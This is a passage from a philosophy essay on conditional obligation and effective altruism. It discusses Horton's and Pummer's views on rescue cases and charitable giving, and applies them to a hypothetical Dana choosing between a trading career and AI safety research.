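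Horton's solution makes your duty depend on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't use that loss as an excuse for leaving the other, so you must save both. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties. First, nobody who made a sacrifice for others would have gone beyond her duty, because being willing to make it would have obliged her to. Second, a person who was willing to help but didn't would have acted wrongly, while a miser who was never willing would have done nothing wrong.

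Pummer instead rejects the rule that you should always choose a permissible act over a wrong one. Suppose you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same and also save another child's foot. You may press neither, but it is wrong to press the first when you could press the second. The rule therefore implies that if you won't press the second button, you should let a hundred children die, which is absurd. Pummer concludes that pressing the first button is wrong but conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given that you won't press the second.

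This makes sense because wanting to keep your arms can justify staying out of the rescue, but it can't justify saving only one child when you will lose your arms either way. In *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, Muñoz and Pummer build a general theory on this kind of distinction, between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify not doing it.

In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer (2016) applies the idea to charity, arguing that it can be wrong to give to a less effective charity even when it wouldn't have been wrong to give nothing. Suppose Dana goes to the trading firm and decides to give away $400,000 a year. One malaria charity would save 80 lives with the money, and another would save 8. If she knows this and has no special reason to prefer the second, she shouldn't choose it, even if it wouldn't have been wrong to keep the money.

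Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, defend the broader principle that anyone who gives to charity should give where the money will do the most good. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects that rescue cases show at most how to treat people who have a claim to be rescued, and may not even show that one must always save the greatest number. A gift to the music school that taught Dana as a child meets no such claim, so Sinclair's argument makes it harder to show that the gift is wrong. But the argument gives her no reason to choose the worse malaria charity, since both charities help people with the same kind of claim.

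The duty to choose the better option applies only when that option involves no greater sacrifice. It doesn't require Dana to take C rather than B, because C pays $500,000 a year less. But once she has accepted C, she may be able to choose between two projects she would enjoy equally. If one is to design tests for a danger that nobody can yet detect, and the other is to improve a training method that an automated researcher could improve for $4 an hour, she should design the tests.

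C is harder to compare with earning to give. If Dana joined the trading firm and gave away $800,000 a year, she would keep $200,000, the same as at C. On the earlier figures, her gifts would add 1.92 units of safety research if money is scarce and 0.96 if it is plentiful. At C she would add 0.7 units through her own research, or 1.3 if she also supervised three newcomers. The trading firm therefore looks clearly better only if money is scarce. Even then, if she would hate trading, ten years of it would be a larger sacrifice than ten years at C, and she could choose C without doing anything wrong.

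Suppose Dana takes C and picks the training method. A friend who knows the field should tell her that the tests would be more useful. If she still won't switch, but her project does at least some good, the friend shouldn't tell her to join the trading firm and keep the money instead.
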